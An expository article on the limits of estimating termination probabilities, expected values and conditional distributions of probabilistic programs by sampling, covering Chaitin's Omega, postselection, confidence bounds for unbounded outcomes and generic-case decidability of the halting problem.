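This probability can't be greater than the termination probability, so a timeout gives a lower bound. If we only need a lower bound, 14,979 runs are enough for the same error and confidence, because we only need to guard against estimates that are too high. The runs that timed out might all stop later, so the runs give no upper bound below 1.

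The table compares two random walks that start at 10 and stop at zero. The fair walk moves up with probability 0.5, and the other with probability 0.501.

| Walk | Stops within 1,000 moves | Stops within 1,000,000 moves | Ever stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 0.752 | 0.992 | 1 |
| Slightly upward | 0.737 | 0.961 | 0.961 |

With a timeout of 1,000 moves, the two walks look much alike. Of the runs still going after a million moves, nearly all will eventually stop in the fair walk, while nearly all will go on forever in the other. The share of runs that have stopped so far doesn't show this difference.

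No algorithm can compute, from each program's text, a timeout that is long enough for that program. Suppose an algorithm could always find a T such that the probability of the program terminating after step T was at most 0.49. It could then follow every coin sequence for T steps and add up the probabilities of the runs that finished. This would estimate the termination probability to within 0.49, which no algorithm can do for every program. Even a timeout of 2 to the power 2ᴸ steps for a program of length L is therefore too short for some programs.

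A proof about a particular program can help us choose a timeout. We showed earlier, using a ranking supermartingale, that the walk that moves down with probability 2/3 takes 30 steps on average when it starts at 10. Since the number of steps is never negative and averages 30, a timeout of 3,000 steps cuts off a run with probability at most 0.01. Chatterjee and colleagues use sharper bounds of this kind to decide how many steps of a program to follow when approximating its expected running time. Their method works for a restricted class of programs and can take doubly exponential time.

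An upper bound below 1 on the probability that a program stops also needs a proof. Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana describe a kind of proof that uses a set of states in which the program cannot stop. If the program starts in this set and leaves it with probability at most p, it stops with probability at most p.

For some restricted languages, an algorithm can search for upper bounds on the probability of termination. *On the Termination Problem for Probabilistic Higher-Order Recursive Programs* (2018) describes such a search for programs at one level of the recursion-scheme language discussed earlier. Combined with lower bounds, the search instantly gave the termination probabilities of several small programs to within 0.01. The paper left open whether an algorithm can compute arbitrarily accurate upper bounds for programs at that level.

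Sometimes a deadline is part of the requirement. If a user needs the right answer within ten seconds, a run still going after ten seconds is a failure, whether or not it would eventually end. Sampling runs with a ten-second timeout can then estimate the probability the user wants to know, which is the chance of getting the right answer in time.

### A single program with an uncomputable probability

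No single algorithm can estimate every program's termination probability to within 0.49. For any one program, however, some fraction is within 0.49 of its termination probability, and an algorithm could print that fraction. Estimating one program's termination probability can be impossible only if the algorithm must achieve *any* requested accuracy. It is impossible in this sense for h, the termination probability of the program in the first section, but the best-known example is the halting probability Ω, introduced by Gregory Chaitin.

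Imagine a universal machine, one that can run any program, reading its program one bit at a time. Whenever it needs another bit, we toss a fair coin. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) defines Ω as the probability that this machine halts. The machine itself determines when it has read enough bits, so no halting program is the beginning of a longer one. The coin produces a particular program of K bits with probability 1/2ᴷ, and therefore

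Ω = the sum of 1/2ᴷ over all programs that halt, where K is the program's length in bits.

If the only halting programs were 0, 10 and 1100, Ω would be 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/16 = 13/16. Its actual value depends on the universal machine.

The first N binary digits of Ω are enough to determine which programs of up to N bits halt. The argument is the same as for h, since each of these programs adds at least 1/2ᴺ to Ω if it halts.

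Ω encodes the halting problem far more compactly than h does. Twenty digits of h determine whether 20 programs halt, while twenty digits of Ω determine this for all 2,097,151 strings of up to 20 bits. *Aspects of Chaitin's Omega* (Barmpalias, 2017) reports a calculation that, for one machine, the first 7,780 digits of Ω contain the answer to the Riemann hypothesis, which was unproved at the time. Even with the digits, extracting such answers would take an unrealistically long time.

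Mathematical proof is also limited, since any given formal system can determine only finitely many digits of Ω. Robert Solovay constructed a universal machine for which ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, cannot determine even one digit.

Like every termination probability, Ω can still be approximated from below. Solovay showed that no such number is harder to approximate. As Barmpalias explains, for any other such number, an algorithm can turn any fraction below Ω into a fraction below that number, with an error at most a constant times as large. If we could compute the error in our approximations to Ω, we could do the same for the termination probability of any other program.

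*Step-Indexed Logical Relations for Probability (long version)* (2015) proves that, for a small programming language, termination probabilities are exactly the numbers from 0 to 1 that an algorithm can approximate from below by listing a rising sequence of fractions. Given such an algorithm, we can write a program that tosses coins for the binary digits of a random number and stops once the digits so far guarantee that the number is below one of the fractions. The probability that it stops equals the sequence's limit.

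### Counting only the runs that end

Testers often report results only for the runs that finish before a time limit. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 runs time out, and 90 of the other 9,000 fail. The failure rate among the finished runs is 1 percent, but the rate among all runs could be anywhere from 0.9 percent, if every unfinished run would eventually succeed, to 10.9 percent, if every one would eventually fail.

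Farhat and Didehvar give an example in which this matters much more. Their program tosses two fair coins. If both land tails, it outputs 0. Otherwise, it runs Q on x and outputs 1 if Q halts.

If Q never halts, every run that ends outputs 0. If Q halts, three quarters of the runs output 1. So the more common output among the runs that end is 1 exactly when Q halts. But if Q halts and the timeout is shorter than its running time, every finished run outputs 0, so the observed share of ones is 0 instead of 0.75.

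Selecting the runs that halt is called postselection on halting. We can't do this in general, because we can't recognize the runs that never halt. Starting many runs at once and using the first to finish doesn't work either, because it favours short runs, which in the example would all give zeros.

If a machine stops with probability one, discarding some of its runs does not let it decide undecidable problems. *Computability Theory of Closed Timelike Curves* (2016) proves this for machines that output 0, 1 or "no response", provided that one of the two answers is at least twice as likely as the other. To find the likelier answer, an algorithm first searches for a run that gives an answer. If this run has probability s, the algorithm then follows all runs until the unfinished ones have a total probability of at most s/10. The unfinished runs are then too unlikely to change which answer is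 more likely.

If the machine may also run forever, the same factor of two lets it decide undecidable problems. Postselected machines can then decide exactly those problems that an ordinary algorithm could solve by asking an imaginary device a finite list of halting questions. The algorithm has to write down the whole list before it receives any answers. (The paper's original subject was computers that send information back in time, and postselection is one way to model them.)

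### When a bare majority is enough

The later version of the time-travel paper includes the question of what happens if the right answer only has to be *more likely* than the wrong one among the runs that halt. In November 2026, Farhat and Didehvar showed that such machines decide exactly the problems that an ordinary algorithm could solve if it could ask halting questions one at a time, using each answer to choose the next. These problems form the class Δ2 from the previous section, which algorithms can decide in the limit.

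One half of the proof shows that the problem is decidable in the limit. For each t, an algorithm can compute the probability of each answer within t steps and guess the most likely one. As t grows, these probabilities approach their final values, so the guess eventually settles on the right answer.

For the other half, take any algorithm that decides a problem in the limit, meaning that its guess changes finitely many times and ends up right. The postselected machine draws a number k, which is 0 with probability 1/4, 1 with probability 3/8, 2 with probability 3/16, and so on, halving from there. If k = 0, it outputs the algorithm's initial guess. Otherwise it runs the algorithm until the guess changes for the k-th time, then outputs the new guess. If that change never comes, it runs forever.

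The table shows the results when the initial guess is 0.

| Number of changes | Right answer | Probability of 0 | Probability of 1 | Probability of halting | Share of halting runs that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 100% |
| 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 5/8 | 60% |
| 2 | 0 | 7/16 | 3/8 | 13/16 | 54% |
| 3 | 1 | 7/16 | 15/32 | 29/32 | 52% |

Each change puts the new guess ahead but halves the lead, from 1/4 with no changes to 1/8 after one and 1/16 after two. The right answer always ends up ahead, but there may be no computable positive lower bound on its lead.

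Requiring 99 percent of runs to halt doesn't make these problems easier. We can run the machine above with probability 1/128 and otherwise output a fair coin toss. The original machine halts with probability at least 1/4, so the new one runs forever with probability at most 1/128 · 3/4, or about 0.6 percent. The coin toss adds equally to the probability of both answers, so the right one is still more likely. The difference is 128 times smaller, but a bare majority is enough. The same construction works for any required halting probability below 1.

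### How much the guarantees restrict the machine

Farhat and Didehvar also determine what a machine can decide under stronger requirements. In the table, ρ is a fixed number between 0 and 1, and a is a fixed number between 1/2 and 1. Each guarantee must hold on every input.

| Probability of halting | Probability of being right, among runs that halt | What the machine can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Computable | Above 1/2 | Only decidable problems |
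| Above 0 | 1 | Only decidable problems |
| At least ρ | At least a | Problems solvable with at most n halting questions listed in advance |
| Above 0 | At least a | Problems solvable with a finite list of halting questions, whose length may depend on the input |
| Above 0, or at least ρ | Above 1/2 | Problems solvable with halting questions that may depend on earlier answers |

In the second row, an algorithm only has to search for one run that ends, since its answer must be right. In the third, n is the largest whole number for which

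ρ · (a/(1 − a))ⁿ ≤ 1.

This formula gives the number of times the leading answer can change before the machine has no probability left to assign. Suppose ρ = 1/4 and a = 2/3, so a/(1 − a) = 2. We start with the smallest permitted halting probability, 1/4, and assign two thirds of it to answer 0, so answer 0 has probability 1/6 and answer 1 has 1/12.

For answer 1 to take over, it needs two thirds of the total. Answer 0's probability of 1/6 comes from runs that have already ended, so it can't decrease. For 1/6 to be only one third of the total, the total must rise to at least 1/2. At a total of 1/2, answers 0 and 1 have probabilities 1/6 and 1/3. For answer 0 to retake the lead, answer 1's 1/3 must be only one third of the total, so the total must rise to 1, which gives probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. A third change would need a total of 2, but the total can't exceed 1, so n = 2.

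Two changes correspond to two halting questions, which we can write down in advance. One program halts if the leading answer ever changes, and another halts if it changes twice. If we know whether each program halts, we know which answer ends up in the lead. In the actual proof, the algorithm changes its guess only when the new answer has nearly two thirds of the total, so small fluctuations don't count as changes.

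Now suppose ρ = 0.99 and a = 2/3. A single change would need a total of at least 1.98, so n = 0 and the machine can decide only problems that an ordinary algorithm can decide. This also follows directly from the right answer having probability at least 0.99 · 2/3 = 0.66 among *all* runs. An ordinary algorithm can therefore find it by enumerating runs, as it can for any coin-tossing checker that is right more than half the time.

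The change between decidable and undecidable is abrupt. If a = 2/3 and the machine must halt with probability at least 0.5, then n = 1 and it can decide the halting problem, but if it must halt with probability at least 0.51, it can decide only problems that an ordinary Turing machine can decide.

A high halting probability is therefore not enough by itself, since machines that halt 99 percent of the time can still decide every problem in Δ2 by a bare majority. An algorithm can find the majority answer if it can compute the halting probability, even if that probability is low. Suppose a machine halts with probability 0.3, and its finished runs so far have output 0 with probability 0.16 and 1 with probability 0.13. The runs that have yet to halt add only 0.01, which is less than the lead of 0.03, so 0 will stay ahead. In general, the algorithm can follow the runs until the remaining probability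 is smaller than the lead.

Knowing the halting probability also makes expected values computable when outputs have a known upper limit. The method is the same as for programs that stop with probability one, except that the halting probability replaces 1.

### Conditioning on evidence

Statisticians also discard runs, but deliberately, to find out what is likely given some evidence. Suppose we learn that the parity program output 1, meaning that the number of tosses was odd, and we want the probability that the first toss landed heads. The first toss lands heads with probability 1/2, and whenever it does, the total is odd. The total is odd with probability 2/3 overall, so the conditional probability is (1/2)/(2/3) = 3/4.

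Rejection sampling estimates such probabilities by running the program many times and keeping only the runs that match the evidence. The kept runs are independent draws from the conditional distribution, so the general formula applies to them. To keep 18,445 runs of the parity program, we need to run it about 27,700 times. If the evidence has a probability of one in a million, keeping that many would take about 18 billion runs.

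Rejection sampling requires every run to end and the evidence to have positive probability. No algorithm can check the second condition for every program, even if every run ends. For example, a program can draw a random whole number k and output 1 if another program Q halts after exactly k steps, and 0 otherwise. The output 1 has positive probability if and only if Q halts. If Q never halts, rejection sampling conditioned on the output 1 rejects every run and never returns a sample.

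Evidence also often has probability zero because it is a measurement that can take any value in an interval. Each exact value usually has probability zero, so no run will match it. Statisticians then define the conditional distribution by a limit or by Bayes' rule. Ackerman, Freer and Roy proved in *On the Computability of Conditional Probability* (2010) that no algorithm can compute these distributions in general, however long it runs.

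### A measurement that encodes the halting problem

Their main example is a model with two random quantities, N and X, both easy to generate. N is the number of an ordinary program, and equals n with probability 4/5 · 1/5ⁿ. X is a number between 0 and 1, generated one binary digit at a time. For each digit, we simulate one more step of program N. If the program halts at that step, the digit is 0 with probability 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/3. Otherwise, we choose the digit by tossing a fair coin.

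All the digits of X are fair unless program N halts, in which case one digit is biased. An algorithm can generate as many digits as needed, because each takes only one more step of the simulation.

Suppose we observe all the digits of X and want to know how likely each value of N is. We number the programs so that program 0 runs forever. Before the observation, N = 3 is 1/125, or 3/375, times as likely as N = 0. After the observation, there are three possibilities:

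| Program 3 | Likelihood of N = 3 relative to N = 0 |
|---|---|
| Never halts | 3/375 |
| Halts, and the digit for that step is 0 | 4/375 |
| Halts, and the digit for that step is 1 | 2/375 |

An algorithm that could compute the conditional distribution from the digits of X could therefore determine whether program 3, or any other program, halts. It would need the digits of a typical X, which it could get by tossing fair coins. Since coin tosses don't help to solve the halting problem, no such algorithm exists. Ackerman and colleagues prove the stronger result that no algorithm can approximate the conditional probability of even one value of N from below, or from above, for most values of X.

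Rejection sampling works if we look at only the first k digits, because these digits have positive probability, and the results approach the right conditional distribution as k grows. But as with a timeout, a program that halts after more than k steps does not affect the results, and no algorithm can compute how large k has to be.

In a second version of the example, the conditional distribution changes continuously with the measurement and still encodes the halting problem, so the difficulty doesn't come from jumps in the distribution. *On Computability and Disintegration* (Ackerman, Freer and Roy, 2015) shows that whenever there is a unique continuous answer, computing it is exactly as hard as finding the limit of a converging sequence without knowing how fast it converges, in the sense that a device that could do either task could also do the other.

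### Why noise helps

Real measurements contain errors, and this can make conditioning computable. Suppose we observe X + E instead of X, where E is an error independent of everything else in the model. Ackerman and colleagues prove that the conditional distribution is computable if E has a bounded, computable density, such as a bell curve. A density is a function that gives the relative likelihood of each size of error.

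With the density of the error, we can use a modified form of rejection sampling that doesn't require an exact match. Suppose we observe the value y, and a run of the model produces X = x. The run matches the observation if the error was y − x, so we keep it with a probability proportional to the density at y − x. For a bell curve, we almost always keep runs with x close to y and rarely keep runs with x far from y. The kept runs follow the conditional distribution.

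In the example with N and X, a bell-curve error with a standard deviation of 0.001 blurs the later digits, so a program that halts after ten steps or more has almost no effect on the conditional distribution. The distribution is computable because the noise hides nearly all the information about which programs halt.

As the noise shrinks, the answers approach those for an exact measurement. However, no algorithm can calculate how little noise is needed to come within a given distance of the exact answer. If one could, we could add that much noise, compute the result, and so approximate the uncomputable distribution to any accuracy.

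## What happens when outcomes have no known upper bound?

Sampling can fail even for a program that stops with probability one. Kaminski and Katoen's lottery is such a program, and an algorithm can read the prize off every finished run. But the prizes have no upper limit, which is enough to make the sample average misleading.

The lottery draws an input i and a number of steps k, and pays 2ᵏ⁺¹ if the ordinary program Q halts on input i after exactly k steps. Suppose Q halts on input 0 after 40 steps and on every other input after one step. The lottery pays 4 for a nonzero input in one run out of eight on average, which adds 1/2 to the expected value. Input 0 also adds 1/2, so the expected value is 1. But input 0's contribution comes from a single prize of 2⁴¹, about 2.2 trillion, which the lottery pays on average once in 2⁴² runs. The probability that a million runs all miss this prize is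 0.9999998.

The average of those million runs will be close to 0.5, and the textbook 95 percent interval will go from about 0.497 to 0.503. If Q never halts on input 0, the expected value is 1/2, and a million runs will look the same. In the very unlikely event that the tester wins the large prize in the last run, the average jumps from 0.5 to about 2.2 million.

### The average converges, but nobody can compute when

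The lottery's expected value is finite, so by the law of large numbers the average over repeated runs converges to it with probability one. But no algorithm can compute from a program's text how many runs are enough.

A lottery with a fixed input x shows why. It draws k with probability 1/2ᵏ⁺¹ and pays 2ᵏ⁺¹ if Q halts on x after exactly k steps, and nothing otherwise. Its expected value is 1 if Q halts on x and 0 if Q doesn't. Suppose an algorithm could find, for every such lottery, a number N such that the average of N runs is within 0.4 of the expected value with probability at least 2/3. We could then round the average of N runs to 0 or 1 to decide whether Q halts on x, and we would be right with probability at least 2/3. No coin-tossing algorithm can solve the halting problem with that reliability, so the supposed algorithm cannot exist.

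If Q halts on x after t steps, the tester wins the fixed-input lottery once in 2ᵗ⁺¹ runs on average. After 2ᵗ⁺¹ runs, there is still a 37 percent chance that the tester has won nothing. Each additional step Q takes before halting doubles the expected number of runs needed for a win.

### No interval is valid for every distribution

Statisticians found a similar obstacle without considering programs. *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* (Bahadur and Savage, 1956) studies classes of distributions in which every distribution has a finite mean, every real number is the mean of some distribution, and any mixture of two distributions also belongs to the class.

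If a method's 95 percent confidence intervals for the mean are valid for the whole class, then whichever distribution in the class the data come from, the interval contains any given number with probability at least 95 percent. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states the theorem in this form. The method therefore can't reliably rule out any wrong value of the mean.

The proof changes a distribution in a way that a sample is unlikely to reveal. Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, and we change it so that it outputs a billion once in a million runs. This raises the mean from 0.5 to 1,000.5, but 1,000 runs of the changed program contain no billion with probability 0.999. A valid interval computed from those runs must contain 1,000.5 at least 95 percent of the time. The two programs nearly always give the same results, so the interval must also contain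 1,000.5 at least 94.9 percent of the time for the original program. If we make the large output rarer and larger, the 94.9 percent rises towards 95, and the same argument works for any number in place of 1,000.5.

Collecting more data doesn't help, because the large output can be rare enough that a sample of any given size will probably miss it. *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (Chen, 2023) explains that the theorem also covers testers who decide after each run whether to continue, as long as they eventually stop with probability one. The theorem also implies that samples give no upper confidence bound on the variance, so a tester can't use the spread of the results to prove that no large outcome is missing.

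### Why lower bounds survive

If outcomes are never negative, those the tester hasn't seen can only add to the expected value, so a single run is enough to compute a lower confidence bound. The outcome of a run has at most a 1/20 chance of being 20 or more times its expected value, so one twentieth of the observed outcome is a 95 percent lower bound. For example, an outcome of 4 gives a lower bound of 0.2.

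Gaffke's method extends this to n independent runs. It adds a zero to the n outcomes and averages all n + 1 numbers with random weights, drawn uniformly from all nonnegative weights that sum to 1. The lower bound is the value that this random average falls below 5 percent of the time. For one run, the rule again gives one twentieth of the outcome, and *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means* (2026) notes that no other valid test is at least as good in every case and better in some. Gaffke conjectured that the method is valid for every n, but did not prove it. *Exact, narrow and fast* (2026) reports that Vlassis and Thomas have since done so.

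Another method uses a series of hypothetical bets to test the claim that the expected value is at most m. A tester starts with one dollar and stakes a fixed share of their money on each run. The run multiplies the stake by its outcome divided by m. If the claim is true, the bets don't make money on average, so the tester has at most a 1/20 chance of ending with 20 dollars or more. Ending with that much is therefore evidence against the claim.

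Zhu and Duchi (2026) prove in *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* that the tester may even choose the share after seeing all the outcomes. If the claim is true, the best share in hindsight still turns one dollar into 20 with probability at most 1/20. Wang and Zhao conjectured this in 2003. The result holds without a maximum outcome, a bound on the variance or any assumption about how rare large outcomes are.

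### Bounds that get close without anyone knowing

Budde and colleagues obtain lower bounds from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. With 95 percent confidence after n runs, the observed share of outcomes up to any given size is within c = √(ln 40 / (2n)) of the true share, for all sizes at once. In the worst case for a lower bound, the largest outcomes are overrepresented by c, so the method sets the largest outcomes, a share c of all runs, to zero before averaging.

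For a million runs, c is 0.00136, which gives a lower bound of about 0.495 for the lottery that pays 4 in one run out of eight. The bound is correct whether the true expected value is 1/2 or 1.

Budde and colleagues call such a method *limit-PAC*, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The definition has two parts:

- For any number of runs, the result is a true lower bound with at least the stated confidence.
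- For every ε > 0, there is a number of runs from which the result is also within ε of the expected value with at least that confidence.

The second part guarantees only that such a number exists. The user never learns whether the bound has come close, and no algorithm could compute the number for the lottery.

They tested the method on the same 44 benchmark values, with between 100 and a million runs. Each tenfold increase in the number of runs reduced the distance to the true value by a factor of 2.6 on average. In a later paper, Budde and colleagues report that 1,000 runs of the model with 15 coupons gave an average of 12.90 and an interval from 11.82 to infinity.

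Removing the largest outcomes wastes runs when most of the expected value comes from rare prizes. Suppose Q halts on x after 40 steps, so the fixed-input lottery pays 2⁴¹ with probability 1/2⁴¹. The trimmed average typically stays at zero until the share of wins exceeds c, which takes about 9 × 10²⁴ runs. Zhu and Duchi's test gives a lower bound of 0.77 on the expected value after 100 wins in 100 · 2⁴¹ runs, or about 2 × 10¹⁴. Both methods are valid, but neither gives a useful bound before the first win.

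### Missing data and missing computation

The same asymmetry appeared when an algorithm had a program's code. Such an algorithm can confirm every true lower bound on the expected value E, but deciding whether E is less than q is Σ2-complete. The table compares the two situations for non-negative outcomes.

| Claim | With the code | With samples only |
|---|---|---|
| E is greater than q | An algorithm can confirm it whenever it is true | A test can confirm it whenever it is true, with a small chance of error |
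| E is less than q | No algorithm can always confirm it | No valid test can confirm it reliably |
| E is less than q, if every run ends and no outcome exceeds B | An algorithm can confirm it whenever it is true | A test can confirm it whenever it is true, with a small chance of error |

In the last row, B minus the outcome is also non-negative, so a lower bound on the expected value of that difference gives an upper bound on E.

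The two obstacles have different causes. A sampler lacks data. Suppose a program tosses 100 fair coins and returns 2¹⁰⁰ if they all land heads and 0 otherwise. Anyone who reads the code can work out that the expected value is 1, but a sampler will almost certainly get only zeros. Unlimited computing power for analyzing the samples wouldn't help, because the theorem of Bahadur and Savage applies to every function of the data, computable or not.

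With the imaginary device that answers halting questions, a reader of the code could confirm E < q whenever it is true, because the code determines every prize and its probability. The lottery is hard for both people, but the reader's only difficulty is finding out when Q halts.

### What a known maximum is worth

If outcomes have a known maximum, the general formula applies again, but a large maximum may make the number of runs impractical. If we cap the lottery's payout at 2⁶¹, for example, the formula gives about 10⁴¹ runs for an error of at most 0.01 at 95 percent confidence.

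We can make better use of the maximum with the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. For the upper end of the interval, we replace the *smallest* outcomes, again a share c of the total, with the maximum. Suppose outcomes can lie between 0 and 100, and 18,445 runs all give exactly 1, so that c is 0.01. The general formula gives an interval from 0 to 2, while this method gives one from 0.99 to 1.99. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the possibility that 1 percent of outcomes are 100.

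Budde and colleagues prove that this interval always lies inside the general formula's interval and is never less than half as wide. With 500,000 runs for each of the 44 benchmark values, the general formula's intervals were 1.72 times as wide on average. When they fixed the error in advance, the general formula required so many runs that their tool timed out after ten minutes on 39 of the 44 values.

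The textbook interval is much narrower. With 1,000 runs per interval, it contained the right value 94.6 percent of the time on average across the benchmarks, and 90.8 percent of the time in the worst case. But in a small example with a large reward that occurs once in 1,000 runs, 95 percent intervals from 500 runs contained the right value only about 39 percent of the time, which is roughly the chance of seeing the reward at least once. The benchmarks are milder, but a tester who has seen no large reward can't tell from the samples whether a program is like the benchmarks or like the example.

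### A bound on the variance

A bound on the variance also restores the guarantee, even if outcomes have no maximum. If the variance is at most σ², the average of n runs is off by ε or more with probability at most σ²/(nε²), by Chebyshev's inequality. For σ = 1 and ε = 0.01, 200,000 runs are enough for 95 percent confidence. Reducing the chance of an error this large to one in a million takes 10 billion runs by this formula.

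The median-of-means estimator needs far fewer. It divides the runs into groups, averages each group and reports the median of the averages:

1. With 4σ²/ε² runs in each group, a group's average is off by ε or more with probability at most 1/4.
2. The median can be off by that much only if at least half of the group averages are.
3. For g groups, the general bound makes the probability of this at most exp(−g/8), since the share of bad groups would have to exceed its expected value by at least 1/4.

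To limit the chance of a larger error to one in a million, 111 groups of 40,000 runs are enough, or 4.4 million runs in total. A single enormous outcome can distort only one group's average, which barely affects the median of the averages. At 95 percent confidence, the method needs 24 groups, or 960,000 runs, so the plain average is better.

The variance bound cannot come from the samples. For the fixed-input lottery, the variance is 2ᵗ⁺¹ − 1 if Q halts after t steps. If the variance is known to be at most a million, Q must either halt within 18 steps or never halt, and running it for 18 steps shows which. An algorithm that supplied a variance bound for every such lottery would therefore solve the halting problem.

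### Finite Markov chains

Structural facts about a program can replace a known upper bound on its outcomes. Budde and colleagues consider finite Markov chains that reach a goal with probability one and collect a reward at each state along the way. The total reward can still be unbounded. For example, a program that tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and returns the number of tosses has an expected value of 2, but it can return any positive whole number.

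Their solution is a *bounding set*, a set of runs whose outcomes have a known maximum. The runs outside it add less than ε to the expected value, so the tester can count them as zero, estimate the rest by sampling and add ε to the upper end of the interval.

To find such a set, the tester needs only three facts about the chain: an upper limit on the number of states s, a lower limit on its smallest positive transition probability, and an upper limit r on the reward in any state. If the smallest probability is u, the chain reaches the goal within s steps from any state with probability at least p = uˢ. As with other finite-state programs, the probability that it is still running therefore shrinks exponentially, while the reward it collects grows only in proportion to the number of steps. The runs that take more than j blocks of s steps add at most

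s · r · (1 − p)ʲ · (jp + 1)/p

to the expected value, so a large enough j makes their contribution smaller than ε.

This doesn't contradict Bahadur and Savage's result, because the three limits also bound the expected value, so the class of possible distributions no longer includes one for every mean.

The method is sound but impractical. For a chain with five states, a smallest probability of 0.05, rewards of at most 1 and ε = 1, the formula requires about 63 million blocks. (The paper gives more than 100 million because its main text uses a looser formula than the one its appendix proves.) The reward inside the bounding set can then reach 314 million, and sampling to within a further error of 1 takes about 2 × 10¹⁷ runs. Solving the linear equations for a chain of this size takes a moment. Budde and colleagues present the result as a proof that sound upper bounds are possible, and their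 tool reports only lower bounds in such cases.

### Cutting runs short when there is evidence

A 2026 result extends the asymmetry to programs that condition on evidence inside loops. Boreale and Collodi (2026), in *Parallelizable Feynman–Kac Models for Universal Probabilistic Programming*, cut every run off after t steps and weight it by how well it fits the evidence so far. Let L be the weighted average output, with unfinished runs counted as zero, and let T be the weighted share of runs that have ended. They prove that the conditional expected value is at least L. If no output exceeds M, it is also at most

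L/T + M · (1/T − 1).

The second term allows for unfinished runs that may still produce the largest possible output. Without a known M, the theorem gives only the lower bound.

The program that counts coin tosses, which has no evidence, illustrates this. After ten tosses, L is about 1.988 and T is 1,023/1,024. If the program never returns more than 100, the upper bound is 2.088. If it can return any number, the theorem gives no upper bound, although a short calculation from the code proves that the expected value is 2.

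Boreale and Collodi estimate L and T with a particle filter, which follows many runs at once and, after each step, copies those that fit the evidence and drops those that don't. Feynman–Kac models provide the mathematical justification for this procedure. The estimates converge as the number of runs grows, but they have no error bound for any particular number of runs. In one example, the paper estimates the same two bounds as 0.402 and 1.596 by plain sampling, and as 0.768 and 0.847 with the particle filter. The two pairs of estimates are too far apart for both to be accurate.

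### Expected running time

A running time is never negative and usually has no known maximum, so samples can give lower bounds on its expected value but no upper bounds. They can't even show that the expected value is finite.

The earlier program, which doubles x at every coin toss until the coin lands heads and then counts down from x, has an infinite expected number of countdown rounds, but the average over any finite number of runs is finite. That average is typically above 10 after 1,000 runs and above 20 after a million, since each doubling of the number of runs raises the typical average by about 1. A tester who makes only 1,000 runs could easily mistake this for a program that takes about a dozen rounds on average.

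As with termination probabilities, a timeout gives only a lower bound on the expected running time, because recording every run longer than T steps as T can't increase the expectation. An upper bound requires a proof about the program, such as a ranking supermartingale.

Some questions about running time can be answered without knowing the average. Budde and colleagues later showed that sampling can give an upper bound on a quantile without a known maximum, because extremely rare outcomes barely affect the quantile, however large they are. In the doubling program, 99 percent of runs take at most 128 rounds of countdown. About two million runs are enough to establish this with 95 percent confidence, even though the average is infinite.

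## Is it easier to be right about most programs than about all?

Whether it is easier depends on how we write programs down and count them. A simple algorithm settles the halting problem for nearly all Turing machines under one standard description of them, but for programming languages that waste no space, every algorithm fails on a share of programs that never shrinks to zero.

The guarantees in earlier sections had to hold for each program separately. Here the checker may fail completely on some programs, as long as they are rare.

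### Machines that fall off the tape

A Turing machine has a head that moves along a tape of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1. Suppose the tape has a left edge and extends forever to the right. The machine is always in one of n states. For each state and each symbol under the head, a table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state, which may be an extra state called "halt". If the head moves left from the first cell, it falls off the tape and the computation ends without reaching the halt state.

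The table has 2n entries with 4(n + 1) options each. Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, prove that a polynomial-time algorithm decides halting for a share of these tables that tends to 1 as n grows. The algorithm runs the machine on a tape of zeros until it halts, its head falls off the tape, or it repeats a state, which takes at most n steps. It answers "yes" if the machine halted, "no" if the head fell off, and "don't know" if a state repeated.

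When a randomly chosen machine enters a state for the first time, that state's table entries have not yet affected the run, so the head is equally likely to move left or right. The head therefore follows a fair random walk until a state repeats. A fair random walk eventually reaches the edge of the tape with probability 1, and one that starts from the first cell falls off within 100 steps with probability 0.92. A machine with very many states is unlikely to repeat a state within those 100 steps.

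For machines with n states, the share of "don't know" answers shrinks slowly, roughly as 0.82/n^(1/4). It is about 8 percent at 10,000 states and 1 percent at around 46 million.

*Generic complexity of undecidable problems* (Myasnikov and Rybalov, 2008) shows that if an algorithm for the halting problem is never wrong, the share of n-state machines it leaves unanswered cannot shrink exponentially fast as n grows. To see why, take any machine with m states and add unreachable states until it has n. The machines made this way are a share 1/(4(n + 1))²ᵐ of all n-state machines, which shrinks only like a power of n. If the unanswered share shrank exponentially, the algorithm would answer for at least one of them once n was large enough. They all behave like the original machine, so searching for that answer would solve the halting problem for any machine, which is impossible.

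For some undecidable problems, the unanswered share does shrink exponentially. In the Post correspondence problem, we get a list of word pairs and ask whether some sequence of them, with repeats allowed, spells the same text from the first words as from the second. The answer is "no" if neither word in any pair is the beginning of the other. Gilman, Miasnikov and colleagues (2007), in *Report on Generic Case Complexity*, show that this test settles almost every list. For lists of 20 pairs, with words of up to 20 letters over a two-letter alphabet, it leaves at most 0.04 percent unanswered.

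### What the typical machine does

Hamkins and Miasnikov's algorithm succeeds because nearly all the machines fall off the tape before doing anything interesting. Always answering "no" would also be right for nearly all of them, as would always answering "yes" if we counted falling off as halting.

The same shortcut works for the much harder question of whether a machine halts on all but finitely many inputs. This question is Σ3-complete, but the answer is "no" for nearly all machines. Suppose each input is a number written as a row of 1s. A machine that falls off a tape full of 1s has read only finitely many of them, so it also falls off on every long enough input.

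If the tape extends forever in both directions, the head has no edge to fall off, and whether a similar result holds is an open question. Hamkins and Miasnikov can still decide halting for a fixed share of these machines. A machine never halts if no entry in its table leads to "halt", and a random n-state machine has such a table with probability (n/(n + 1))²ⁿ, which tends to 1/e², or about 13.5 percent, as n grows.

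The result also depends on how we number the states. In *On the Generic Undecidability of the Halting Problem for Normalized Turing Machines*, Rybalov (2017) considers tables in which early entries cannot refer to high-numbered states. Every machine has an equivalent of this kind. But no algorithm that is never wrong can decide halting for a share of these tables that tends to 1 as the number of states grows, whichever kind of tape the machines use.

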